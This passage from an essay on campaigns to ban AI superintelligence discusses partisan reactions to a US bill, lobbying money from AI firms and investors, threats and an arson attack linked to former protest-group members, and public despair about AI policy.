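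The American bill could make the division worse. Its sponsors are a socialist and the chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and they want it to be a priority for Democrats if the party wins Congress, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The conservative site RedState has attacked it as "AI Doomerism", a successor to what it calls the global warming craze. RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026) repeats a claim that ControlAI drafted the bill in London with money from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. That claim goes too far. According to the TIME report that RedState quotes as proof, ControlAI wrote the British bill and was only consulted on the American one. But the funding and the advice are real, and a campaign that hopes to win over Republicans should expect to explain them.

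Sanders has answered that he can live with the charge of alarmism, because being "asleep at the wheel" would be worse for a parent or grandparent. Miotti instead stresses that ControlAI works with both parties, that its ban would not affect AI for defence and business, and that Vice President J.D. Vance has told companies to stop if they are "building Frankenstein". Miotti's approach seems wiser for an organisation that needs Republican votes. Some Republican support already exists. Republicans and Democrats jointly sponsored a bill in July that would make companies keep the ability to shut their systems down, and the Los Angeles Times reports that about half of Republicans think AI is developing too fast, compared with three-quarters of Democrats.

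Trump has made the word "superintelligence" harder for the campaign to use. In September he told the United Nations that America would encourage superintelligence, and he ordered his administration to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" because "artificial" sounded fake. A voter who has picked up the new term may think a ban on superintelligence would also ban chatbots. Campaigners will have to say each time what they want to ban, for instance systems that could overpower governments.

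### Money on the other side

Companies will probably spend money to oppose a campaign that begins to threaten their profits. Leading the Future, a network of political committees, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It favours candidates who want light national rules in place of stricter state ones. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress, who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of the most advanced models.

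Supporters of regulation responded by raising money too. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded a rival network, and Anthropic gave $20 million to one of its groups in February 2026. Such fundraising may be necessary in American elections, and having a founder from each party helps keep the issue from splitting along party lines. But Anthropic's donation also lets opponents present the dispute as one AI company paying to hold back another, which many sceptics already suspect. ControlAI and PauseAI can answer that suspicion more simply, because they want to stop Anthropic as well.

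### Threats and violence

Someone who believes that a few hundred engineers are about to kill everyone may decide that violence against them is justified. In November 2025 OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside after a threat it linked to a former member of Stop AI, a small protest group. Stop AI said the man had assaulted another member and renounced nonviolence, and that people feared he might get a weapon and use it on AI company employees. The group expelled him, warned the police and the companies, and repeated that it was committed to nonviolence.

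In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man and accused him of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. He had written about the danger of AI and had been a member of PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack and said he had held no role in the organisation. Opponents blamed it on warnings of extinction, while campaigners replied that peaceful movements give frightened people a better option than violence.

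Two cases can't show how much the plain extinction message adds to the risk of violence, since people also threaten executives over jobs, rents and wars. Whatever the size of that risk, organisers can reduce it by directing anger at laws and company policies, not publishing where employees live, and reporting threats promptly, as Stop AI did. They can also explain why violence wouldn't achieve its aim. If one company's staff were hurt, its competitors would keep building the same systems, and legislators who had been willing to meet campaigners would stop doing so.

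Trazzi's July march shows how easily protesters can lose sight of their demand. According to Financial Express, he led the crowd in chanting expletives at Altman and Amodei, although his group's only demand is a joint promise from such executives. The chant may have pleased the marchers, but it can't have made that promise more likely.

### Worry without hope

Despair is much more common than violence, and its harm is harder to see. In a CBS News poll from May, two-thirds of Americans thought that government policy certainly or probably would not ensure that people use AI appropriately (CBS News, 2026). Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who expects self-driving trucks to take his job, brought up *The Terminator* when a reporter asked him about AI. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it, you know," he said. He is already aware and concerned, and he would probably agree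 with another frightening video without acting on it.

The campaigns offer people like him something to do, and the theory of fear appeals suggests this should help. Writing an email takes a minute, but he may well doubt that anyone reads it. ControlAI could tell supporters afterwards which legislator replied, who agreed to a meeting and who signed the letter. It has better news to report than most campaigns, because 70 parliamentarians asked for a ban that almost nobody in Westminster would have discussed a few years earlier. It would also have to tell supporters that the government said no, and what ControlAI plans to try next.
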